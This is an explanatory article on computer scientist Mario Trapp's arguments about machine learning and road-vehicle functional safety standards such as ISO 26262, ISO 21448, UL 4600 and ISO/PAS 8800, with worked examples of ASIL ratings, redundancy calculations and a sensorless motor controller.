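# Mario Trapp on artificial intelligence and the functional safety standards for road vehicles

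## What do the car-safety standards ask for, and who is Mario Trapp?

Functional safety is the part of car engineering that deals with failures in electronics, such as a steering motor that pulls to one side or a brake controller that stops responding. Since 2011 the car industry has had its own standard for it, ISO 26262. Its methods work well when engineers can list the dangerous situations in advance and specify what every component must do in them. Automated driving makes both tasks harder, because open traffic keeps producing situations that nobody listed, and much of automated driving relies on machine learning, where a component's behaviour comes from training data. Mario Trapp, a computer scientist in Munich, argues that part of the safety work must therefore move from development into the car's operation.

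Trapp (born 1976) studied in Kaiserslautern and took his doctorate there in 2005, according to his Technical University of Munich (TUM) profile, *Prof. Dr. Mario Trapp*. That year he joined Fraunhofer IESE, a software-engineering institute in Kaiserslautern that belongs to Germany's Fraunhofer network for applied research, and he headed its Embedded Systems division from 2009 to 2017. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. habil. Mario Trapp*, he became acting director of Fraunhofer ESK in Munich on 1 January 2018 and permanent director on 1 May 2019. ESK is now the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS. He has also been a full professor at TUM since 1 June 2022, according to the same page, with a chair in Engineering Resilient Cognitive Systems. In the description of his TUM lecture, *Engineering Resilient Cognitive Systems (CIT 4230005)*, he writes that the failure of autonomous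 vehicles to come into broad use is "not due to ML but to the lack of safety assurance".

### How ISO 26262 turns a hazard into requirements

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, an older general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic (E/E) systems. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains the limits of this definition. Harm means injury to people, so damage to the car does not count. Because risk cannot be eliminated entirely, the aim is to remove unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable in the context. The standard also does not cover a system that does exactly what its designers intended, even if the result is harmful. The scope statement of ISO's *Road vehicles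 — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), the part on the concept phase, contains the same exclusion: the document "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems".

Work starts with an item definition, which describes the function at the level of the whole vehicle. For example, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) analysed automated lane centring for the US road-safety agency NHTSA in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*. An item needs at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator, which for lane centring are roughly a camera, a computer and the steering. In the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers list the ways the item could malfunction, such as steering when it should not, and pair each hazard with the driving situations in which it could hurt someone. Each pair is called a hazardous event. The pairing can take a lot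 of work. Brewer and colleagues went through 48 operational scenarios for lane centring and 201 for ordinary hydraulic brakes.

Each hazardous event then gets three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). Controllability refers to what the driver or anyone else involved can still do in time to avoid the harm. It runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

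Exposure rates how likely the car is to be in the situation, not how likely the fault is. Motorway driving is an everyday situation, so its exposure is high even if the steering fault occurs once in a century. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024), a study of automated HARA, describes exposure as the likelihood of the hazard itself, which loses this distinction.

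A lookup table turns the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A (lowest) to D (highest), or into QM (quality management), which means that ordinary good engineering practice is enough. The levels below come from the standard's first edition, as Brewer and colleagues reproduce it. The number after each level is the sum of the three class numbers.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
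|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM (3) | QM (4) | QM (5) |
| S1 | E2 | QM (4) | QM (5) | QM (6) |
| S1 | E3 | QM (5) | QM (6) | A (7) |
| S1 | E4 | QM (6) | A (7) | B (8) |
| S2 | E1 | QM (4) | QM (5) | QM (6) |
| S2 | E2 | QM (5) | QM (6) | A (7) |
| S2 | E3 | QM (6) | A (7) | B (8) |
| S2 | E4 | A (7) | B (8) | C (9) |
| S3 | E1 | QM (5) | QM (6) | A (7) |
| S3 | E2 | QM (6) | A (7) | B (8) |
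| S3 | E3 | A (7) | B (8) | C (9) |
| S3 | E4 | B (8) | C (9) | D (10) |

Schildbach's rule of thumb is that a sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. It holds in all 36 cells. Half are QM, and only one is D. The rule applies only if none of the ratings is zero. S3, E4 and C0 also add up to 7, but the event gets no ASIL because people can generally control it.

An event at S3 and E4 is rated ASIL B if a driver can simply correct the error (C1), but ASIL D without such a driver (C3). Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate cars at Levels 4 and 5 of the engineering association SAE's scale of driving automation, where the car must cope without a human fallback, so they adopted C3 for all of them. They also split Level 2, where the driver is supposed to supervise constantly, into one case where the driver is engaged and one where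 the driver is not. One reason was that people in simulator studies took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake after less than an hour of automated driving.

A hazard that arises in many situations is assigned the highest ASIL among them, a rule that Trapp's runtime proposals would loosen. Engineers then write a safety goal with that ASIL, which is a top-level requirement that describes the function without specifying the technology. For lane centring, the goal might be that the system must not steer the car out of its lane. Engineers derive functional safety requirements from the goal, such as detecting the fault, warning the driver or switching to a backup, and then derive technical requirements for particular hardware and software. Each new requirement inherits the highest ASIL of the goals or requirements it is derived from. Engineers may assign lower ASILs to two redundant elements if they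 are sufficiently independent and each could satisfy the requirement alone.

Engineers draw the process as a V. They refine goals into requirements and requirements into a design down the left arm, write the code and build the hardware at the bottom, then work up the right arm, verifying each level against the specification opposite. The ASIL sets how rigorous the process must be. For hardware, the requirements include a target rate of random failures, which Schildbach gives as 10 per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C. Software does not wear out. Its errors come from faulty specifications and coding mistakes, so the standard prescribes methods instead of a failure rate. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software techniques, which the standard recommends more or less strongly according to the ASIL. For example, graceful degradation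 becomes "highly recommended" at ASIL C, and independent parallel redundancy only at D.

The process does not produce a figure for the remaining risk. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out that ISO 26262 contains no explicit criterion for acceptable risk and does not quantify how much its measures reduce risk. They argue that this mattered little for driver assistance, because a human who could overrule the system served as the benchmark, but a self-driving car has no such benchmark.

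### Hazards without a fault, and the safety case

A lane-centring system can follow a strip of fresh tar because it looks like a lane marking, even when the camera works and the code runs as written. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and there is none here. Such hazards fall under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), often shortened to SOTIF. The standard traces them to "functional insufficiencies", meaning that either the specification left something out or the sensors and algorithms perform less well than the situation requires. The circumstance that exposes the weakness, in this case the tar strip, is called a triggering condition. The standard covers automation from Level 1 to Level 5 and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have trusted methods.

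ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know them and whether they are hazardous. Known hazardous scenarios take a lot of work but are manageable, because engineers can test them and then improve the system, restrict the function or hand control back to the driver. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the main difficulty, because engineers can only search for them, on the road and in simulation, and estimate what the search has missed. The standard has one clause for known scenarios and one for unknown scenarios, and both end with an evaluation of the residual risk. Salem and colleagues note that ISO 21448, unlike ISO 26262, explicitly requires acceptance criteria, although it mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for rating the risk.

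UL 4600, a US standard, centers on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The safety case in ISO 26262 is narrower. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) defines it in its glossary as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that the development documents show they have been met. UL 4600 gives developers more freedom in their methods but requires more of the argument. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who developed UL 4600 with Underwriters Laboratories, described it as a set of requirements and lessons learned that informs what goes into the safety case and is flexible enough not to hold back a fast-moving technology.

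The first edition came out in 2020, and the third, with examples for autonomous trucks, came out in March 2023. The standard applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, and the safety argument has to cover everything their safety relies on, including roadside infrastructure and maintenance. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to extend its lists of things to consider.

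In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a publicly available specification for AI elements and concentrates on machine learning.

These documents overlap, and a manufacturer usually needs several of them. Thomas Wiltschko, who manages the safety of driver assistance at Mercedes-Benz, says in the Fraunhofer IKS interview *Safety Is Essential for the Acceptance of These Systems* that companies have to identify the overlaps and dependencies to build one complete safety case without duplicating work. ISO 26262, the base standard, is also being revised. Work on Part 3 began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, and the new vocabulary part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, was still a working draft in March 2026.

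### Standard, certificate and type approval

A manufacturer that uses the word "certified" may mean only that it has followed ISO 26262, a voluntary standard that no law in the EU or the United States directly requires, as Schildbach explained in 2018. The standard still matters in court. Under German law as Schildbach described it, a manufacturer could escape liability for a defect by proving that the state of technology at delivery gave no way to avoid or recognise it. For functional safety, ISO 26262 more or less represented that state, so a manufacturer that had ignored the standard would have found this hard to defend after an accident.

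A certificate is an assessor's statement that a product or process conforms to a standard. Its value depends on who the assessor is and what the assessment covered. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) names both self-assessment and independent assessment for UL 4600.

In the EU, the law requires a public authority to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may put it on the market. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets conditions for this type approval for automated driving systems. Salem and colleagues quote the condition most relevant to the standards, which is that the manufacturer must define acceptance criteria for the residual risk in the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of road types, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the function is meant to work. ISO 26262 does not supply these criteria.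 The United States has no type approval for cars; manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards.

Institutes that sell safety work do not always distinguish certificates from approvals. *Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS*, a profile of the services Trapp's institute offers, describes the institute's safety cases as the basis for "successful certification", which could mean a certificate or an approval. A safety case is not itself a certificate or an approval, but a good one helps with getting either.

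### What a learned component changes

In the V-model, somebody writes a specification, somebody else writes code, and a tester compares the two. Salay and colleagues explain how a machine-learned component departs from this. A network that finds pedestrians in camera images learns its behaviour from training examples, which take the place of a specification. These examples are necessarily incomplete, and they may include few safety-critical cases because such cases are often rare.

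More diligence would not produce the missing specification, because nobody can state a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like. There is evidence that people, too, need examples as well as rules to grasp such categories. Engineers can still write part of the specification. They can require the component to "identify pedestrians" and trace that requirement back to a hazard, specify what the training data must contain, and add partial rules. Salay and colleagues, for example, suggest discarding any detected pedestrian taller than nine feet. But engineers cannot write a full account of which images count as a pedestrian, which a tester would need to check the component against.

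The errors also differ, because engineers must assume that a trained model will sometimes fail even when the hardware is sound and the code has no bugs. Testing gives only a statistical guarantee on the model's error rate, and the actual rate over a finite number of trips may differ from the estimate. Training the same model again on the same data can produce a different network, so safety evidence for one version does not automatically apply to the next. This analysis dates from 2017, but its account of errors still holds. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) also names the probabilistic behaviour of AI as a source of the safety problem, and judges ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient on their own for Levels 3 to 5.

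Salay and colleagues thought machine learning might be the only workable approach to perception, and they recommended relaxing the demand for a complete specification there. But at high ASILs they doubted that better training data alone would ever make the error rate low enough. They proposed safeguards around the component, such as several differently trained pedestrian recognisers whose disagreement signals a possible error, or a "safety envelope" that restricts the component to behaviours already known to be safe.

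## Where does Trapp think the standards stop fitting machine learning?

Trapp objected to the standards before he worked on machine learning. His habilitation thesis, *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015), dealt with machines that connect to others their designers didn't know about, such as cars that jointly manage a junction. He wrote that all existing safety methods assume a completely specified system with predictable behaviour. He read IEC 61508, the standard from which ISO 26262 was derived, as prohibiting the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults, and even prohibiting moving software to other hardware when a component fails. He considered the methods behind the standards outdated but wanted to keep their basic ideas, which he called "a corridor we cannot leave". A system that adapts itself would have to be at least as safe as a conventional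 one, and its adaptations would need checks comparable to those the standards demand during development.

Three years later, Trapp, Weiß and Schneider (2018) brought AI into the argument. In *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management*, they named it, along with automation and cooperation between systems, as a source of uncertainty that hampers established safety methods and standards.

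### From open traffic to the worst case

Trapp's writings since then contain an argument with four premises:

1. Safety belongs to a system in its environment, so nobody can judge a car's safety without knowing where and how it drives.
2. Engineers cannot completely predict or specify an open environment such as public traffic.
3. If they fix all safety requirements before release, they must therefore assume the worst case.
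4. A car designed for the worst case is too expensive or too timid to be useful.

He concludes that the car must do part of the safety engineering itself, in operation, where it faces one situation at a time.

Few safety engineers would dispute that safety depends on the environment, since a HARA already rates each hazard by driving situation. Trapp goes further in *Understanding resilience* (2022), the first of his four Fraunhofer IKS blog posts on resilience. He argues that a system can only work safely if its developers predict the environment correctly, understand it, specify it and then build the system to suit it.

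Trapp thinks open traffic makes this impossible because the list of situations never ends. His example in the second post, Fraunhofer IKS's *The Complexity Challenge* (2022), is a rule to slow down near parked trucks because they could hide people. The rule is sensible, but a car would need endlessly many like it. Trapp accepts that engineers could often build an analytical model of the context in theory. In practice, he argues, they cannot describe the context in enough detail, and simplifying it enough to make that possible would take away too much of the car's usefulness.

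His example of timidity comes from the last post, Fraunhofer IKS's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023). A driverless shuttle that stops as soon as a pedestrian comes too close would never get going again in a crowd.

In his September 2025 talk, *Resilience Revisited*, Trapp (2025) compared a braking distance of 24.1 metres with one of 9.6 metres. The figures fit a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 4 and at 10 metres per second squared, and the higher rate is about the limit for tyres on a dry road. Trapp complained that engineers mix comfort with safety when they base their calculations on the braking that passengers find pleasant instead of the braking that is physically possible. But the shorter distance is only safe if the road is dry, so the car would have to detect its context to use it.

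In *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, Weiss and Trapp (2019) argued that strict worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. This is the most disputable premise, because manufacturers can instead restrict where and when the car drives itself until designing for the worst case becomes affordable.

Trapp wants resilience, which he defines as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts". He builds on the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie, who defined resilience as dependability that persists through changes. Trapp includes changes nobody could foresee. In his usage, a robust system keeps doing the same thing under harsher conditions, while a resilient one changes what it does, like an ant colony that reorganises itself when its old habits no longer work in a new habitat.

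Trapp concedes in *The Complexity Challenge* that unpredictability also limits this remedy. The car can only reason with concepts that its engineers have given it. It does not need to recognise a camel to work out that it cannot drive through a solid body. But when those concepts do not cover a situation, the car can only report it to the engineers and react safely, perhaps with an emergency stop, which is itself dangerous on a motorway.

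### The saw-blade cover and the safety constitution

In the same 2025 talk, Trapp extended the argument from single cars to populations of machines. He asked his audience to imagine many autonomous agents, connected to one another and to the cloud, that pursue a common goal with no central node responsible for safety. He asked why "the same safety approaches used for a saw blade cover" would work there. A cover works because the blade stays in place and everybody knows what it can do.

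If people also take part, and people and machines influence each other's behaviour, the whole system starts to look like a society. Trapp suggested it might make sense to govern it like one, under a "safety constitution". Operators and policymakers would act as a legislature and write the rules. Some components would act as an executive and intervene when those rules were broken, and a judiciary could ban offending systems or their manufacturers.

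Trapp offered this as a thought experiment, and it leaves out the hardest part, showing that a given set of rules keeps the risk acceptable. It also has little to do with ISO 26262, which deals with the functions of one vehicle. It is closer to the problem in his 2015 thesis, where systems had to coordinate with no common authority over them.

### A safe system with an unsafe component

Trapp does not expect engineers to make the learned component safe. In *Why Safety Matters*, an essay he wrote before he took his Munich chair, he called safe machine learning technically infeasible at the time and said engineers could only try to make the whole system safe despite the unsafe component. He still held this view in 2025, when he wrote on a slide that the task was "not about Safe AI but about Safe Systems".

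He also keeps the old benchmark that new technology must not increase the risk for anyone in traffic. In the essay he warned against lowering it to suit what AI can do, and wrote that "five-to-eight orders of magnitude worse than today" could not be an option. He did not derive the figure. For comparison, five to eight orders of magnitude above the ASIL D target for random hardware failures would be between one failure per 1,000 hours and one per hour.

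Trapp described four levels of work to Hans-Thomas Hengl in the interview *We have to maintain a view of the overall safety concept*, which also appeared in Fraunhofer IKS's 2019/2020 magazine. The first is to make the AI more robust and easier to understand. Because the AI will still make more errors than conventional software, the second level adds a conventional monitor that checks its output and passes it to the controls only if the check succeeds. A monitor designed for the worst case at all times would make the product uneconomic, so at the third level the system assesses the risk of the current situation and adapts its safety concept. The fourth is continuous safety management, in which the manufacturer starts with a limited system, learns from field data and extends the system through short update cycles. Trapp insists throughout that the system must also be useful, and he told Hengl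 that a car parked in a garage tends to be safe but is not available.

Trapp's traffic-sign example shows how engineers can work on the AI itself. An ordinary network turns an image into a label such as "speed limit 20 km/h". The version Trapp showed in 2025 first detects concepts that people can check. For the 20 km/h sign, these are a round shape, a red border, a white main colour, and the digits 2 and 0, with no 1 and no 5. The 120 km/h sign differs only in having a 1, so engineers can see which single error would turn one sign into the other and add protection there. For stop signs, Trapp proposed a "Safe Octagon", in which a learned detector and a classical image-processing algorithm both look for the eight-sided shape. If the car finds a white triangle but cannot read its symbol, it can still treat the sign as a general warning.

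This only helps if the network really detects each concept separately. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) explains why ordinary training images are not enough. In real traffic, stop signs are the only octagonal signs and the only ones with the word "STOP", so a network cannot learn to tell the shape from the word. The study's data set of 7,227 generated images therefore contains signs that do not exist in real traffic, such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

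Colleagues at Trapp's institute have pursued the same idea. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2025) summarises their work on using such models to strengthen the safety argument for camera-based perception. Traffic signs are a favourable case, however, because authorities designed them from a small set of shapes, colours and symbols, and no such set exists for pedestrians.

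### What carries over from each standard

Much of the evidence on the standards comes from a seminar that Trapp helped organise in April 2024 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises the discussions among the seminar's 38 participants. Trapp is one of the report's four editors, but no passage is attributed to any individual, so the findings do not count as his own statements.

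ISO 26262 still suits the ordinary hardware and code in an automated car. Engineers know how these fail because hardware follows physical laws and code follows logical ones. This knowledge, called a fault model, lets them work out what to control and test. The Dagstuhl participants found no comparable theory for learned models. Those in one session concluded that, for now, such models should be used only in functions whose failure is acceptable, where engineers could also gain experience with them. Those in another session thought a learned component should not radically change system safety engineering, because safety is a property of the whole system, although it does require more rigour and some new methods. Trapp goes further in his essay and calls for "disruptively new ways of assuring safety".

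Another problem is that ISO 26262 assumes engineers can produce all the evidence for a safety claim at design time, as Reich and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, Trapp's former institute, point out. Werling, Faller and colleagues, who describe the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025), object more to the principle that engineers must resolve every error they find. If a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre, engineers who test enough will always find cases where its perception fails. They can make these cases rarer but can never eliminate them all.

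Werling and colleagues don't see this difficulty in driver assistance up to Level 2. A lane-keeping system could turn the wheel too hard for any driver to hold, which calls for an ASIL D safeguard, but a simple limit on the steering force is enough and needs no perception. The driver can correct the gentler steering errors that remain. Trapp's argument therefore applies mainly from Level 3 upwards, where the driver can correct errors only to a limited extent or not at all.

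ISO 21448 (SOTIF) is a better fit because it covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Werling and colleagues say it puts more emphasis on scenarios and continues development after release, using feedback from the field. Trapp's TUM lecture also focuses on SOTIF in its introduction to safety methods. But the Dagstuhl participants called SOTIF "notoriously ambiguous" for assessing machine learning, and noted that it gives no guidance on how much residual risk is acceptable. Manufacturers must set a limit for the whole car themselves and then translate it into targets for the camera, the software and other components. Werling and colleagues find the standard vague on how to do this. They see the same gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which is written as if this translation had already been done.

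No known public statement by Trapp mentions UL 4600, but its approach is close to what he called for in *Why Safety Matters*. He thought it too early for generic standards on safe AI, because they would rest on guesses. He wanted each system to have its own safety case, from high-level goals down to specific evidence, and to be monitored in the field. A UL 4600 safety case can accommodate a learned component in this way, but the developer still has to supply the missing evidence that the pedestrian detector is good enough. Trapp also complained about glossy marketing material with titles like "safety case". The Dagstuhl participants added that the industry has no standardised structure for safety cases, and that those for autonomous systems need updating throughout development and operation.

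### A V-model with probabilities

Werling and colleagues, from BMW, the safety consultancy Exida, the engineering firm Eracons and TUM, agree with Trapp that the existing standards alone cannot validate a car at Level 3 or above. Their remedy differs from his because it keeps the V-model and adds probabilities to it. Engineers set a limit for acceptable risk and identify scenarios in which the car could behave dangerously. They design a redundant system, measure how uncertain each part is, and simulate the whole system in these scenarios to estimate the remaining risk. Monitoring continues after release, but engineers make most of the safety argument beforehand.

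A simplified example in the paper shows why redundancy matters. A car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 trials may still fail in the next one, so the calculation adds one failure and one success to each record. The estimated failure probabilities are then 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors fail together:

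p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

If engineers tested the car only as a whole, they would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Testing the sensors separately reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

The result depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume because a camera, a lidar and a radar work differently. If heavy spray blinded two of them together in one encounter in 10,000, that alone would raise the failure probability to about nine times the calculated figure. The Dagstuhl participants warned against claiming diversity without proof that components are sufficiently different, and treated common causes of failure in redundant learned components as an open research question.

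BMW used this framework to develop a Level 3 system and get it approved, which is strong evidence against the broadest version of Trapp's cost argument. But BMW made the environment more predictable by limiting the system to motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and Trapp says this kind of restriction sacrifices too much usefulness. He also expected early products to have many restrictions, which manufacturers could loosen as they learned. It is unclear whether the method still works at an affordable cost in a city, where far more factors can affect perception and may affect several sensors at once.

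### What classical safeguards give up

The conventional monitor at Trapp's second level also has a drawback. In all the fields they discussed, especially aviation, the Dagstuhl participants saw classical safeguards around learned components as a way to gain confidence. But they found that such safeguards significantly reduce the benefit of machine learning, its ability to generalise to cases nobody programmed. A classical algorithm would make the learned detector unnecessary if it could recognise every pedestrian, and if it can't, it will sometimes overrule a correct detection.

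This supports Trapp's claim that fixed monitors make a car drive too cautiously, but it also weakens his case for relying on conventional checks to contain an unsafe component. Some experts at Dagstuhl expected that, for the foreseeable future, engineers would establish the integrity of such systems by experiment rather than by following a rigorous process. That would require extensive testing if the gap is close to Trapp's five to eight orders of magnitude.

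The participants also had no settled principle for what to do when a monitor and a learned component disagree. For Trapp's octagon, the cautious choice is fairly clear, because an unnecessary stop at a junction usually does little harm. The choice is much less clear for a possible pedestrian on a motorway, where braking hard when no one is there can cause a rear-end collision.

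## What has Fraunhofer IKS added through ISO/PAS 8800 and assurance after release?

Fraunhofer IKS influenced the standards most directly through ISO/PAS 8800. Simon Burton, rather than Trapp, led that work as the institute's scientific director for safety assurance. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *AI regulation and AI standardization*, this was the first time a representative of the institute took such a leading role.

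The institute also places the whole international working group "under the auspices of Fraunhofer IKS", which overstates its role. The group belongs to ISO, and in the foreword ISO credits only its subcommittee for vehicle electronics. According to DIN, the project began on 10 September 2021 in WG 14, a working group on safety and AI. That month ISO (2021) presented the plan to GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles. ISO published the finished 172-page document in December 2024.

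Trapp has made no known public comment on ISO/PAS 8800, and the slides of his 2025 talk cite only ISO 26262. He had earlier thought it too soon for generic standards on safe AI, and the specification's introduction partly supports this view. ISO explains there that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification instead focuses on principles for an assurance argument, the part of the safety case that deals with the AI element. Each project has to write this argument for itself.

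### From a vehicle hazard to a requirement on a network

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the HARA to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who pass safety requirements down to the AI element. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also covers some AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, which applies only where safety depends on the car's awareness of its surroundings. An engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance is one example.

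Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how the process works for a network that finds stop signs in camera images. Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, wrote it for the British standards body BSI. Vehicle engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many images it takes of each and how far it needs to brake. From this they derive three requirements:

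- The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must correctly report none in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These requirements only make sense together with the software that uses the network's output. At 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1% would mean about 18 phantom stop signs a minute, so the car must wait until several frames agree. This works well against random errors but badly against an advertising board that looks like a stop sign, because the board can fool the network in frame after frame.

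Engineers must also define the input space, which is everything the network might process. Hawkins divides this into the road conditions, which come from the ODD, and the technical form of the images, such as their size and resolution. The training and test data must cover this space. ISO defines a separate life cycle for datasets. Engineers analyse how flaws in the data could cause dangerous outputs, set requirements for the data, check the data against them and later maintain the dataset. For example, they might find that the data contains too few stop signs half hidden by branches.

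ISO/PAS 8800 also contains a model of how such errors arise. For example, gaps in the training data make a network less robust, so it gives the wrong output for an unusual image, which creates a hazard at the level of the car. Engineers trace these chains of causes, look for measures that break them, and test whether the measures work. If the network meets its requirements in only part of the input space, they must report this to the vehicle engineers, who can add another sensor or restrict the ODD. The assurance argument brings together the requirements, the evidence and the known weaknesses.

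### The missing route to an ASIL

*Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for not defining how a machine-learned component can achieve an ASIL. A team that has to deliver a traffic-sign detector at ASIL B therefore cannot look up what it must do.

Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke of CARIAD propose filling the gap by adding three phases to development, in which engineers prepare the data, train the model and deploy it. For each phase, they specify properties the output must have, such as robustness, and methods to test for them. Borrowing from IEC 61508, they rate each method's rigor, and more effective methods receive a higher ASIL. Felix Stahl, a developer at Volkswagen, reports that the concept helped his team find "white spots" in its choice of training data.

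The proposal follows ISO 26262's approach to ordinary software. Engineers have decades of experience with how that standard's methods prevent coding errors, but CARIAD does not show that a network tested with the proposal's most rigorous methods makes few enough dangerous errors for ASIL D.

The gap exists because a fault-free network that misreads a sign falls under SOTIF, which uses acceptance criteria where ISO 26262 uses ASILs. Manufacturers still need a way to connect the criteria and the ASILs, because the same braking function can have an ASIL and depend on a network.

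A revision that could address this has only just begun. ISO received a proposal for a full standard, ISO 8800-2, on 3 March 2026. On 16 March it abandoned an earlier plan for a second part of the existing specification, which appears in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define the vocabulary and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to set general requirements for any kind of AI, and requirements specific to machine learning are to follow in later parts. A direct answer to CARIAD may therefore take years.

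WG 14 began two companion reports on 2 June 2026 that may help sooner. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* is about worked applications, and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* is about the measurements that an ASIL argument would need.

### A motor without a position sensor

The institute's most detailed public example of the specification in use concerns an electric motor. A motor controller has to know the angle of the rotor to supply current at the right moment. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) replace the sensor that measures this angle with a neural network in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, a white paper by the chipmaker Infineon and Fraunhofer IKS. The network estimates the angle from the motor's currents and voltages, which saves the cost and space of the sensor.

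Scholz and colleagues first simulated how wrong the angle could be before the motor's speed deviated too far, with limits of 2% in speed and 10 milliseconds in duration. Some errors of 5° to 10° were still acceptable, but they chose a stricter tolerance of 3° to leave a margin. They then defined robustness as a condition that must hold for every disturbance m in a specified range D:

Pr(|θₘ − θ| ≤ 3°) ≥ 0.95 for all m in D

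Here θ is the network's estimate from undisturbed inputs, and θₘ is its estimate from disturbed ones. The range includes current and voltage readings that are up to 5% too high or too low, random noise, and signals that drop out for up to four time steps. The network passed these tests, with more than 95% of its estimates inside the tolerance. It had trouble with bias, a constant offset in the readings, which an ageing sensor can cause.

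The 95% threshold does not distinguish between scattered bad estimates and an unbroken run of them. The test motor turns at up to 6,000 revolutions per minute, so 10 milliseconds is one full turn at top speed. Scattered bad estimates within that turn may do no harm, but an unbroken run could.

Scholz and colleagues also checked what happens when engineers convert the trained network to run on Infineon's AURIX chip. Importing the model, reducing the precision of its numbers, optimising it and generating code can each add an error:

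E(import) + E(precision) + E(optimisation) + E(code) ≤ 1°

An error of 1° corresponds to about 0.017 in the network's sine and cosine values. More than 95% of the measured deviations were below 0.005, or about 0.3°. The white paper's second criterion, a mean squared error of at most 0.005, is much too loose for a 1° limit because it would allow typical errors of 4° or more. This does not change the result, since the measured value of 0.0000029 corresponds to roughly 0.1°. But Scholz and colleagues did not test the code-generation step separately, because they assumed that it worked correctly.

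To catch errors that remain in operation, Scholz and colleagues tried four out-of-distribution detectors, which raise an alarm when inputs look unlike the training data. No single detector was good enough for all disturbances. Even the best detector for bias did not catch it reliably, and the network also handled bias badly. They recommend adding conventional plausibility checks at system level, which are similar to the monitor in Trapp's four levels of safety work.

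Infineon's *AURIX™ TC4x microcontrollers for embedded AI application development receive safety assessment* describes the chip's AI accelerator as ASIL D compliant and reports a favourable assessment under a framework that Fraunhofer IKS developed from ISO/PAS 8800. The ASIL covers only the hardware that runs the network, so a perfectly working chip will still compute a wrong angle if the network has learned the wrong relationship.

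A motor is also an easy case for Trapp's argument about open environments, because engineers can list its inputs and the ways they go wrong. The institute is now working on a harder case, pedestrian detection, in a German research project with 24 partners and a budget of 34.5 million euros. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes how the partners will develop a safety argument for it in three increasingly complex use cases between March 2025 and February 2028. The institute co-leads the work on the formal basis of the argument, and its researchers want to write safety requirements as contracts between components and calculate how far each component fulfils its contract, and with how much confidence.

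### Keeping the safety case true after release

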